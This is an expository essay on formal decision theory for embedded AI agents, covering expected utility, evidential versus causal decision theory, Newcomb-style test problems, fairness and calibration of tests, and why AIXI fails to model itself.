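# What a formal decision theory for an embedded AI agent must do, and how much of it runs as code

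## Agents, decision rules and what it means to be embedded

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will cause. It developed in philosophy and economics, and AI researchers adopted it to describe what an ideal program would do. Most of it treats the agent as separate from the world. The agent is given options and picks one, and the world changes in response. But a robot or a program on a server is an *embedded agent*, a physical part of the world it reasons about and acts on.

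A decision theory is *formal* when its rule is precise enough that two people who start from the same inputs will compute the same choice. "Do whatever is best" fails this standard, because two people can both accept it and still disagree about every case. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that a formula for choosing can also serve as a step-by-step procedure: take in beliefs and observations, compute a number for each available action, and carry out the action with the highest number. A person or a machine could follow such a procedure. A formal rule can still be a bad one, such as a rule to pick the action whose name comes first in the alphabet.

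### Expected utility

The number in question is nearly always an expected utility. A utility is a score for how good an outcome is for the agent, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those scores, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the general form:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

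Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, *U*(*o*) is the utility of *o*, and *P*ₐ(*o*) is the probability of *o* supposing the agent does *a*.

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a part to a workshop. It can drive through a furnace hall or take a longer route outside. Arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late 7, and never arriving 0. In the hall there is a 0.2 chance that the robot's processor overheats and shuts down; otherwise it arrives on time. The hall therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The outside route is certain to get the robot there late, so it scores 7, and the robot should take the hall. If the chance of overheating were 0.4, the hall would score only 6 and the robot should go outside. The robot values the outcomes the same way in both cases, and only the probability that it overheats if it drives through the hall has changed.

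Most machines choose more than once, and the standard vocabulary for repeated choice comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. At each step the agent takes an *action* and the environment returns a *percept*, an observation together with a reward. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history the agent might observe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines the environment as a function that takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each possible next percept. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of every possible history. The agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting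 for less.

A policy specifies an action for every reading the agent might get, including readings that never come. Suppose the robot has a heat sensor at the entrance to the hall that reads "hot" on a quarter of all runs. On those runs the chance of a shutdown is 0.8, and on the others it is zero, so the overall chance is 0.2, as before. Turning back at the entrance takes time, so a delivery after turning back is worth only 6. The policy "go on if cool, turn back if hot" scores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, against 8 for driving on whatever the sensor shows. In some theories, the agent chooses the whole policy before any reading arrives and then keeps to it, which is called updateless choice.

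### Two readings of "if the agent does this"

The discussion so far takes the probabilities *P*ₐ(*o*) as given. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows why an embedded agent cannot do this. The paper adds a hidden state *s*, a fact about the world that the agent cannot see and that may influence both its action and the percept it receives. When *s* influences both, "the probability of this percept if the agent does *a*" has two natural readings, and each yields a different decision rule.

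Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the action as evidence. The agent asks what it would expect to find on learning that it had done *a*, and picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_{e} P(e \mid a)\,u(e), \qquad P(e \mid a) = \sum_{s} P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a)$$

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent asks what doing *a* would bring about, and picks the action with the highest value of

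$$\sum_{e} P(e \mid do(a))\,u(e), \qquad P(e \mid do(a)) = \sum_{s} P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s)$$

In both, *e* is a percept and *u*(*e*) is its utility. *do*(*a*) is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. On a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, one sets the action to *a*, ignores every arrow leading into it, and recomputes only what lies downstream. The formulas differ in one factor. EDT uses *P*(*s* | *a*), the probability of the hidden state given the action, while CDT uses plain *P*(*s*), on the grounds that an action gives no reason to revise one's beliefs about things it does not cause.

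If the action carries no information about the hidden state, the two factors are equal and EDT and CDT always agree. This holds for an agent outside its world, because such a world is assumed to contain nothing about the agent except the actions it has sent in. They can disagree when the world contains other traces of how the agent decides.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of such a trace is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

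| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent takes one box because it treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

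A CDT agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, because nothing it does now can alter them. If *p* is its probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, and so will almost always have left the opaque box empty.

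Philosophers have not settled which choice is right. One-boxers argue that people who take one box end up with more money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of CDT reply that the case rewards irrationality. They say that it may be wise, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but that leaving $1,000 behind is a mistake once the boxes are on the table. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

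The case for CDT is easier to see in an example where treating the action as evidence seems foolish. Suppose half of all people carry a parasite that makes them ill and also fond of cats. Carriers stroke a kitten 80% of the time when they get the chance, and everyone else does so 20% of the time. Illness has a utility of −10, and stroking the kitten adds 1. An EDT agent treats stroking as evidence that it is infected, so it scores stroking at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and refraining at 0.2 × (−10) = −2. It therefore refrains, even though this does nothing for its health. A CDT agent keeps the probability of infection at one half either way, gets −4 for stroking and −5 for refraining, and strokes the kitten.

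EDT agents do better in the box problem and CDT agents do better in the kitten problem, although the two problems appear to have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to the hidden state, which in the box problem is set by a predictor that reasons about how the agent decides, unlike the parasite in the kitten problem. Functional decision theory, their alternative to both rules, is based on that distinction.

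Newcomb's problem can arise with realistic predictors. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues mention employers judging whether a new hire will prove trustworthy, and add that an AI system is easier to predict than a person, since the predictor may have the AI's source code.

Both rules are formal in the sense given above, but only once someone has supplied the inputs. EDT requires a probability distribution that covers the agent's own actions. CDT also requires a causal diagram, and two people who draw its arrows differently can apply the same rule to the same probabilities and reach opposite choices. When the agent is itself part of the diagram, most of the difficulty is in getting the inputs right.

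### The dualist picture and the embedded one

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts the two pictures using two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei, who is clever enough to model the whole game in his head, looks for the presses that score best. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy and her decision are both part of the world she is trying to improve. She will take only one action, and that action is itself a fact about her world. The usual instruction to maximise assumes a function from actions to rewards, and she has no such function available, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare that action with the alternatives.

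A formalism built for Alexei is *dualist*, and Meulemans and colleagues call its agents "decoupled". The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that nothing in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy. The dualist assumption works well enough for a chess program, because the pieces have no effect on the computer. It fits the robot in the furnace hall poorly. The robot has all four of the complications that Demski and Garrabrant say set an embedded agent apart.

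**It has no fixed input and output channels.** In the dualist picture, heat reaches the robot as a number from a sensor. In the hall, heat also bypasses the sensor and changes how the processor computes. The boundary between agent and environment is also open to choice. Suppose a small controller on the circuit board slows the processor when it gets too warm. Slowing down is an action if the controller counts as part of the agent, and otherwise something that happens to the agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) collects arguments that there are often several sensible places to draw this boundary, and that the choice can change results as basic as which policy is best.

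**It is smaller than the world.** Textbook Bayesian reasoning starts from complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that the evidence contradicts. The robot cannot store even one complete hypothesis, because a full account of the hall would have to include the state of the memory that stores the account. It must use a coarse model that is false in detail, but the textbook method's guarantees generally assume that one of the hypotheses is true. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) makes this limit precise for an agent that runs as a process inside its environment, where the number of internal states available to the agent limits the behaviour it can produce.

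**It can reason about itself and change itself.** The robot might lower its own clock speed before entering the hall, or replace its route planner with a faster one. Everitt and colleagues observe that a machine needs a reliable model of its own workings to check and repair itself, and that most machines with this much autonomy so far have been space probes and robots in places deadly to people. A self-model lets the robot predict what it will do. Before changing itself, the robot must also use its current planner to judge whether the altered robot will still pursue the same deliveries.

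**The agent is made of the same parts as the world.** The robot's processor obeys the same physics as the furnace, and computing produces heat. Suppose the 0.2 chance of a shutdown applies to a robot that arrives with a cool processor, and a minute of hard planning at the entrance raises it to 0.4. A robot that plans for a minute but still uses 0.2 will score the hall at 8 and drive in, although its planning has already cut the score to 6. The agent's parts can also work against each other. If the designers tuned the motor-control subroutine only for speed, it may run the motors hot while the planner is choosing actions to keep the processor cool.

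Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these as four separate problems. An agent can rebuild itself only because it consists of parts, and a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, which makes its own output hard to separate from everyone else's. Suppose the factory runs twenty of these robots on the same software, and each one that drives into the hall makes it hotter. A robot working out its route is then also working out, or very nearly, the routes of the other nineteen. This makes the choice of route a Newcomb problem, although there is no predictor. Under EDT, the robot treats the heat the others would add as a reason to avoid the hall. Under CDT, it holds its existing beliefs about their routes fixed and considers only the heat its own trip would add.

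## What the requirements are and how to test for them

A theory for an embedded agent has to handle all of these complications at once, so comparing theories takes a list of requirements and a way to tell whether a theory meets them. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that neither of the two standard formulations of decision theory describes an ideal procedure that a machine could approximate. They recommended further work on choosing whole policies and on reasoning with logical counterfactuals, which suppose that a fixed computation gives an output it does not give.

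*Desiderata for decision theory*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, lists 29 things that a finished theory should deliver. It mentions Garrabrant inductors, which are algorithms that give reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that work in its October 2016 newsletter (MIRI 2016), so the list dates from autumn 2016 at the earliest, and its verdicts on what was solved are from that period.

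How hard a requirement is to meet depends on the setting. An agent may find the best action given unlimited time and still be useless on a robot that has half a second to choose. It may also do well in a dualist environment but badly in one that contains copies of it. Benson-Tilsen therefore lets many of his requirements vary with the agent's resources, the agents it is compared with and the kind of environment it is in.

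### Benson-Tilsen's four groups

Under *optimal bounded reasoning*, Benson-Tilsen asks for a reasoner that answers as many questions as it can, as accurately as it can, using as few computing resources as it can. If some method reliably answers a question in a given time, the reasoner should not take much longer. It should also be efficient on a real machine. He gives neither entry a verdict, but he says a solution would be a theorem that some reasoner is optimal or that none can be.

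*Philosophically sound reasoning* has four entries. The agent's thoughts should reliably correspond to parts of the world, which he thought existing AI frameworks had partly solved. The agent should also reason as a part of the world would, and use its observations to work out which part it is. He thought this might already be possible for agents that reason in formal logic, if they condition on statements such as "my algorithm receives this input". He left open how to answer questions like "what if we humans carried out this plan?", which he called thorny but important. He thought reasoning about exotic environments, such as worlds with time travel or unlimited computation, could wait. One reader doubted that the question about human plans was important or had a solution, and thought that exotic worlds might matter a great deal, because most of the value an agent could achieve might lie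 in them.

The largest group is *optimal decision-making*, with sixteen entries. A few looked easy, such as weighing likely environments against unlikely ones, which follows almost directly from maximising expected utility. The problem of finding the best action when only the agent's actions matter was partly solved. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can do this in dualist environments, and some programs that choose actions by searching for proofs can do it in a wider range of environments. The problem was mostly open when computing time also counts against the agent. He knew of no general theory under which an agent would stop thinking when more thought would overheat its circuits, and how to choose which computations are worth running was also open.

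Trial and error can correct some of these failures, but Benson-Tilsen gives a case where it cannot. Suppose that one of a program's actions crashes the operating system, which stops training before the program receives a penalty for that action. The worst outcomes are therefore missing from its training data.

He called one entry in this group a key open problem, namely that an agent should take account of other parts of the world that run or predict its decision process, as in Newcomb's problem or the factory with twenty identical robots. He credited timeless and updateless decision theory with significant progress, but considered both underspecified because they rely on logical counterfactuals, which nobody had defined. He considered cooperating with similar agents and resisting blackmail to be special cases of the same problem.

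*Philosophically sound decision-making* has seven entries. Benson-Tilsen called reflective stability crucial because analysing an agent's decision rule is of little use if the agent then replaces it. He thought it fairly easy to build an agent that is stable in a technical sense, but much harder to find a natural, understandable rule that is stable. Another entry requires accurate beliefs about "the world in which I take this action given this input". He found this abstract and hard to formalise, but suspected that several other entries depend on it.

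He also doubted whether AI designers need any of this, since suitably amplified human judgement might settle the philosophical problems well enough. He still favoured the work because a theory could take a long time to develop and researchers cannot easily do the steps in parallel.

### Five properties

Many of the 29 entries overlap. The ones specific to embedded agents reduce to five properties, and each can be tested with a standard problem or a simple case that reveals when an agent lacks it.

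| Property | The agent passes if | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling | its hypotheses include a world that contains the agent and its decision process, and it predicts its own actions correctly | Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy |
| Self-location | it gives a definite probability to each place, time or copy that fits its observations, and acts on those probabilities | Sleeping Beauty |
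| Computation-awareness | it has usable probabilities for facts it has not yet computed, and stops computing when the cost exceeds the expected gain | Overheating processor |
| Sound counterfactuals | it ranks its options correctly even when it can predict which one it will take | Five-and-ten problem |
| Reflective consistency | it keeps its decision rule when offered a free replacement | Newcomb's problem, with a chance to change the rule before the prediction |

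In Sleeping Beauty, a person wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, remembers no earlier waking, and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Philosophers disagree, so the pass condition requires definite probabilities but not particular values. The five-and-ten problem is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, which is difficult only for an agent that reasons about its own source code.

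A single problem can only show that an agent lacks a property, because an agent can pass without having it. For example, a program with the fixed instruction "take the larger bill" passes the five-and-ten problem without reasoning about alternatives.

### Requirements that conflict

An agent with sound counterfactuals should not avoid an action forever because of a false belief about it. But while the agent avoids the action, it never sees the evidence that would correct the belief. Benson-Tilsen describes an agent that expects a swarm of bees if it takes the $10 bill, so it never takes the bill and never learns that there are no bees. Reinforcement learning programs avoid this problem by exploring, which means trying actions that currently look bad. However, Benson-Tilsen also requires that an agent never risk a catastrophe just to gather information, and he says that the two requirements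 seem to conflict directly.

One reply is that the agent can calculate whether an experiment is worth running. Suppose the furnace hall is in fact safe, so that driving through it is worth 10, while the outside route is worth 7. The robot is 99% sure that the hall would shut it down, which would be worth 0. It therefore values one trial at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is 6.9 less than going outside. If the hall turns out to be safe, the robot gains 3 on every later delivery, but it gives this a 1% chance, so it expects to gain only 0.03 per delivery. Even if someone can restart it after a shutdown, the trial is worthwhile only if more than 230 deliveries remain. If the robot had been 50% sure, two remaining deliveries would have been enough.

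The calculation takes the 99% as given. If faulty reasoning produced that figure, the estimate of an experiment's value is faulty too, and Benson-Tilsen points out that the agent may be unable to detect this with the reasoning it has. A designer can require the robot to try every action occasionally, but that could destroy the robot if it can't survive a shutdown.

Self-modelling conflicts with sound counterfactuals too. An agent that models itself well may become certain that it will not take some action *A*. Demski and Garrabrant show what happens if it then computes the probability of a result *B* given *A* in the usual way:

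$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes that a model of an agent should contain everything the agent considers possible and nothing more. Under a strict version of that condition, the agent cannot suppose that it takes an action it is certain it will not take, so the better it knows itself, the fewer alternatives it can evaluate. The essay suggests that many remarks that sound like such suppositions are about the future. Someone who chose room A, found nothing and says "I should have chosen B" may mean that rooms like B are the better choice next time. This interpretation works for a robot that makes the same delivery every day, but it doesn't help with a choice the agent will face only once.

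Keeping to a plan can also conflict with learning. An agent should carry out its earlier plans, or it cannot rely on its own future actions. But it made those plans when it had computed less and had less accurate opinions about which policies were good. Benson-Tilsen found no clear rule for when the later agent should carry out the earlier plan.

### What makes a test fair

Suppose a factory manager gives a bonus to every robot that runs EDT, whatever the robot does. EDT robots would earn more than CDT robots, but not because they make better decisions. The usual safeguard is to compare agents only on *fair problems*, in which an agent's result depends only on what the agent does. Benson-Tilsen requires the agent to do as well on every fair problem as any other policy would. He adds a version for machines with limited resources, in which the problem may also penalize the agent for the time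 and memory it uses.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is fair in this sense, because any two agents that make the same choice leave with the same amount. A variant called Transparent Newcomb, in which the agent can see inside both boxes, shows that "what the agent does" has to include what it would do. The predictor always puts $1,000 in the small box, and puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full. An agent that would take both never sees the large box full, and it leaves with $1,000 because of a choice it never faces.

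Not everyone accepts that results in fair problems show which choice is rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that taking both boxes in Transparent Newcomb is rational, even though people who leave the small box usually end up richer. Defenders of CDT say the same about the original problem. But an engineer deciding which program to install has to compare the results that different programs would get, whether or not philosophers call the best-performing one rational.

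In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski turns that engineering view into a definition. Philosophers often present a decision problem as a set of beliefs plus a list of available actions. Demski calls this a *decision-point*. A *decision procedure* is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action. He defines a *decision problem* as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a utility and a world, possibly with some randomness. The utility measures how well the procedure did, and the world is a record of what happened.

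In Transparent Newcomb, the problem first calls the procedure on the decision-point "the large box is full", and fills the large box or leaves it empty depending on the answer. It then calls the procedure again on what the agent actually sees, and pays out. The problem may call the procedure any number of times, but it may not read the procedure's source code. This restriction excludes the factory manager's bonus, because two procedures that always return the same actions cannot get different results.

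### The Smoking Lesion and calibration

A test can also be unfair because it gives the agent false information. The standard example is the Smoking Lesion. In it, smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, so the two are strongly correlated. The agent would enjoy smoking whether or not it has cancer. On the usual account, CDT agents smoke and EDT agents abstain. *Smoking Lesion*, a reference page on the problem, calls it needlessly confusing and recommends an equivalent version with a parasite, which is the kitten problem under another name.

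Demski argues that a CDT agent cannot face this problem as described. With the figures from the kitten problem, half of all people and 80% of smokers have the lesion. But if everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, so only half of smokers have it. A CDT agent that knows how it decides must either reject the statistics or conclude that they do not apply to agents like itself. A population of EDT agents would not match the statistics either, since none of them would smoke.

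One way to rescue the problem is to let the lesion influence the decision itself. A contributor to *Counterfactuals*, an online discussion of the case, replies that a procedure with a built-in disposition to smoke is a different decision theory from the one under test. Another way is to let the lesion act through an urge the agent can feel. Once the agent notices the urge, its choice gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so an EDT agent would smoke as well. This argument, which philosophers call the Tickle Defence, removes the disagreement the problem was meant to show. Commenters on *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT* note that the scenario has no agreed version.

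Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure when the beliefs the problem gives the procedure match what happens when that procedure runs. He offers two definitions, and in both the procedure has no memory of earlier calls and works only from what the current call gives it.

*Observation calibration* concerns the agent's beliefs after an observation *o*. Let *P*_D be the true probabilities of different worlds when procedure *D* is in the problem. The beliefs supplied to *D* must then satisfy

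$$P_{\text{supplied}}(w) = P_D(w \mid o) \quad \text{whenever } P_D(o) > 0$$

for every world *w*, and the agent's estimates of utility must be accurate in the same way. The Smoking Lesion fails for CDT, because the agent believes that 80% of smokers have the lesion when the true share is 50%. Transparent Newcomb passes. If an agent would take both boxes, it never really observes a full large box, so the condition places no limit on the beliefs that the predictor uses when it imagines that case.

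*Subjective-state calibration* is stricter about imagined cases. The problem supplies a complete state of belief each time it calls the procedure. Those beliefs must match the true probabilities across all the runs in which that state occurs, including runs where it occurs only in the predictor's imagination. Transparent Newcomb fails this test for an agent that would take both boxes, because the predictor asks what the agent would do if it were certain that the large box was full, when the box is empty. Making the agent believe only that the box *appears* full repairs the problem, because the agent must then allow that it may itself be imaginary. But a state of belief may occur several times in one run, so the definition needs a rule for counting the occurrences, and that rule already commits the tester to a view on self-location.

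The choice of definition can affect which theory performs best. Observation calibration admits problems in which a predictor imagines things that never happen, and these favour updateless theories, whereas subjective-state calibration favours theories in which the agent acts on what it has learned. Demski prefers observation calibration because he thinks it covers more problems, though he says he could be persuaded that the two are equally general.

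EDT has its own problem with calibration. If an agent is certain not to take an action, its calibrated probability for that action is zero, and EDT cannot evaluate the action. One remedy is to assume a "trembling hand", meaning that the agent takes every action with some tiny probability. This is a form of exploration, but in a theoretical analysis the probability can shrink towards zero and the exploration causes no real damage.

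David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, had already objected to requirements of this kind. He accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but saw no reason to limit decision theory to such agents, because people who know themselves imperfectly also need to know what to do. Demski answers that Lewis is thinking of advice for existing people, whereas a designer has no reason to build in a flaw. This answer is less convincing for a machine too small to model itself fully, since its self-knowledge will be incomplete whatever the designer intends. Demski accepts that real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances and that Bayesian updating does not always correct them. He would give up calibration only for a guarantee about what the agent eventually learns.

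A tester should compare two decision rules only on problems that are calibrated for both. If a problem is calibrated for only one rule, the other cannot lose on it. Demski usually counts this in the other rule's favour, because a designer who installs that rule need not worry about a situation that can never arise.

### Whether rival theories answer different questions

Some of the disagreement about test problems may arise because the theories evaluate different things. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on embeddedness failures, distinguishes three kinds of theory. An *action theory* evaluates single actions and treats the agent as separate from the world; CDT is the main example. A *policy theory* evaluates whole policies and allows the world to respond to the policy itself as well as to the actions, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does. He puts functional decision theory and some forms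 of EDT in this category. An *agent theory* is for choosing which agent to build, given that the agent will be a physical thing in the world. Action theory has by far the most applications, from economics to reinforcement learning. Wyeth knows of no general solution for agent theory.

For the robots in the factory, these are three separate questions. An action theorist asks which route this robot should take now, given how hot the hall is. A policy theorist asks which rule for choosing routes would work best if all twenty robots followed it. An agent theorist also asks how long the planner should run and whether the factory should have bought a cooler processor. "Drive through the hall" can be a good answer to the first question but a bad one to the second. On this view, CDT and its rivals may not contradict each other. The philosopher William MacAskill takes a similar position on the prisoner's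 dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He says defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* divides the subject differently, into how to score a gamble, what to suppose when considering an action, and how choices at different times should fit together. CDT, EDT and functional decision theory all score gambles by expected utility but differ on what to suppose.

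Demski argues that once people agree to judge procedures by their average results on calibrated problems, they have a common standard, so the theories are not simply answering different questions. By that standard, the procedure that leaves the small box behind in Transparent Newcomb does better. His second argument is that an agent's many decisions belong to one agent because they serve a shared purpose, much as a shark's skin and fins both help it swim. Advice that is good for one decision but bad for the agent as a whole makes the agent's decisions work against each other. If a robot would pay in the morning to stop itself from making a certain choice in the afternoon, the advice it will follow in the afternoon is flawed.

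The second argument depends on the agent wanting the same thing at both times, and Demski allows that it may not. An agent that has seen how a coin landed may care only about the world it is in, not about how it would have fared had the coin landed the other way. In that case, acting on what it has learned does not conflict with its purpose. He sketches a way to cover both kinds of agent, in which each fact can count partly as a fact about what the agent values, but says he has not worked out the details. His first argument matters more for someone designing a robot, because the designer has to choose a single procedure for all the robot's decisions.

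## Where AIXI fails the tests

AIXI is a natural first theory to test because Hutter defined it completely, leaving the user very little to supply. It has unlimited computing power. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program could approximate, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, but Hutter meant it as a standard of general intelligence that real programs could approach.

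### The definition, step by step

The definition begins with the environments that AIXI treats as possible. Each environment *ν* assigns a probability *ν*(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ∥ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) to the percepts up to step *t* if the agent takes the actions up to step *t*. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which *ν* assigns no probability. A percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

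Each environment must also be *lower semicomputable*, meaning that some program can approximate its probabilities from below. The program prints increasing estimates that approach the true value and never exceed it, but it never shows how close they are. One such number is the chance that a randomly generated program eventually stops. Anyone can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and raising the estimate each time one stops. But a program that is still running might stop later or never, so this procedure never gives an upper limit.

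Some of these environments have programs that print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. The probabilities for the next percept then add up to less than 1, and such an incomplete distribution is called a *semimeasure*. Hutter could not exclude these environments, because no general method can determine which programs will stop printing percepts.

AIXI gives each environment a weight of 2^(−*K*(*ν*)), where *K*(*ν*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for *ν* on some fixed reference computer. One extra bit halves the weight. The weighted sum of all the environments is the *universal mixture* *ξ*:

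$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$$

When a percept arrives, AIXI multiplies the weight of each environment by the percept's probability in that environment. Suppose the robot at the furnace hall has only two hypotheses, a three-bit program describing a safe hall and a five-bit program describing a hall that shuts robots down. Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, so the hall is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the robot prefers it to the outside route, which is worth 7. Then the heat sensor reads "hot", which has a probability of 0.1 in the safe hall and 0.8 in the dangerous one. The rescaled weights become one third and two thirds, the value of the hall drops to 3.3, and the robot goes outside.

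The last step is the choice of action. If *m* is the last step whose reward counts, AIXI picks

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \cdots + r_m)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \parallel a_{1:m})$$

where *r* is the reward in each percept. The formula alternates between taking the best action at a step and averaging over the percepts that might follow. Every "max" stands for a decision that AIXI expects to make itself, by this same rule. Other versions have no last step and give later rewards less weight instead.

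AIXI predicts using Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would make *E* errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most *E* plus a term that grows like √*E*. For prediction, the choice of reference computer changes such limits only by a constant. No similar result exists for choosing actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses unlucky choices of reference computer that make AIXI misbehave drastically. On some computers, for example, one of the shortest programs might describe a world where leaving the charging dock means zero reward forever. An AIXI robot could then stay in the dock and never find out that this is false.

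### Why AIXI is outside its own hypotheses

AIXI's environments are lower semicomputable, but its choices are harder to compute. To choose between two actions, it must compare their expected rewards, which a program can only approximate. The worse action may look better for a long time before the estimates switch order. If the estimates stay level, no finite amount of computing can distinguish a tie from a difference still too small to detect. Hutter's original formula for an endless future adds another difficulty, because it values an action on the condition that the agent survives forever.

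Leike and Hutter show that, with this formula, no program that keeps revising its guesses is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices. They get a more manageable version by changing the formula and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin *ε* of the best.

| Level | What a program can provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value, to any accuracy requested | The best move in chess |
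| Lower semicomputable | Rising estimates that approach the value from below | Every environment AIXI considers, and their mixture |
| Limit computable | Estimates that may rise and fall but eventually settle, without any sign that they have | AIXI within a margin *ε*, using the changed formula |
| Beyond limit computable | No sequence of estimates that is sure to settle | AIXI with Hutter's original formula and an endless future |

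An environment that contained AIXI would have to generate AIXI's actions, so some program would have to approximate their probabilities from below. But AIXI takes one action with probability 1 and every other action with probability 0. The first action whose estimate rose above zero would therefore be AIXI's choice, and the program would have computed it exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that, for at least some reference computers, no program can compute AIXI's choice, even for the version with a margin *ε*.

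An agent has a *grain of truth* when its hypotheses include the process that generates its experience. AIXI has one whenever its environment is lower semicomputable, which Leike and Hutter consider a weak assumption because the class of such environments is so large. But AIXI loses its grain of truth when the world contains another AIXI. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an AIXI computation produces the copy's moves, and none of AIXI's hypotheses generates them. AIXI therefore fails the self-modelling test. If all twenty factory robots ran AIXI, none of them could form a correct hypothesis about how much heat the others would add. A single AIXI robot would not need such a hypothesis, because it treats its own actions as inputs rather than predicting them.

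AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, has the same problem. It considers only programs up to length *l* and runs each for time *t*. To make one choice it has to run all of them, which takes longer than *t*, so AIXItl is too slow to be one of its own hypotheses. Bensinger (2014) makes this objection in *The Problem with AIXI*, through a dialogue between a fictional defender of AIXI and a critic who represents Bensinger's own views and Yudkowsky's.

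The defender replies that AIXI's hypotheses include every computable reasoner. One of these, the defender argues, must reason correctly about machines like AIXI, just as human mathematicians reason about things that no program can compute. AIXI will come to rely on that reasoner if it predicts better than the others. The critic answers that AIXI judges programs only by how well they have predicted its percepts. For every program that treats AIXI as a physical machine, he says, a simpler one fits the same past percepts but is wrong about what would happen if someone altered the machine. AIXI would favour the simpler program until the alteration happened. The dialogue does not prove that such a simpler program always exists.

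Critics often combine this objection with two others, that AIXI assumes nothing in the world can alter its policy and that it does not account for the risk of damage to its own hardware. Neither depends on how hard AIXI is to compute. An ordinary chess program has both faults, because its model of the world contains only the board.

### Joint AIXI

The obvious repair is to stop treating actions as inputs. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent for which each hypothesis is a single program that produces both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call Joint AIXI. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), Wyeth recalls believing he had solved the problem when he first thought of the idea.

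Joint AIXI has a universal prior *ξ*_U over whole strings of alternating actions and percepts. It predicts the next percept by conditioning on the history *h* and on the action it is considering:

$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}$$

Each hypothesis now gives the agent's actions a probability, so an action changes the hypotheses' weights. A hypothesis that gave a left turn high probability gains weight when the robot turns left. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world, which makes it a sequential form of EDT.

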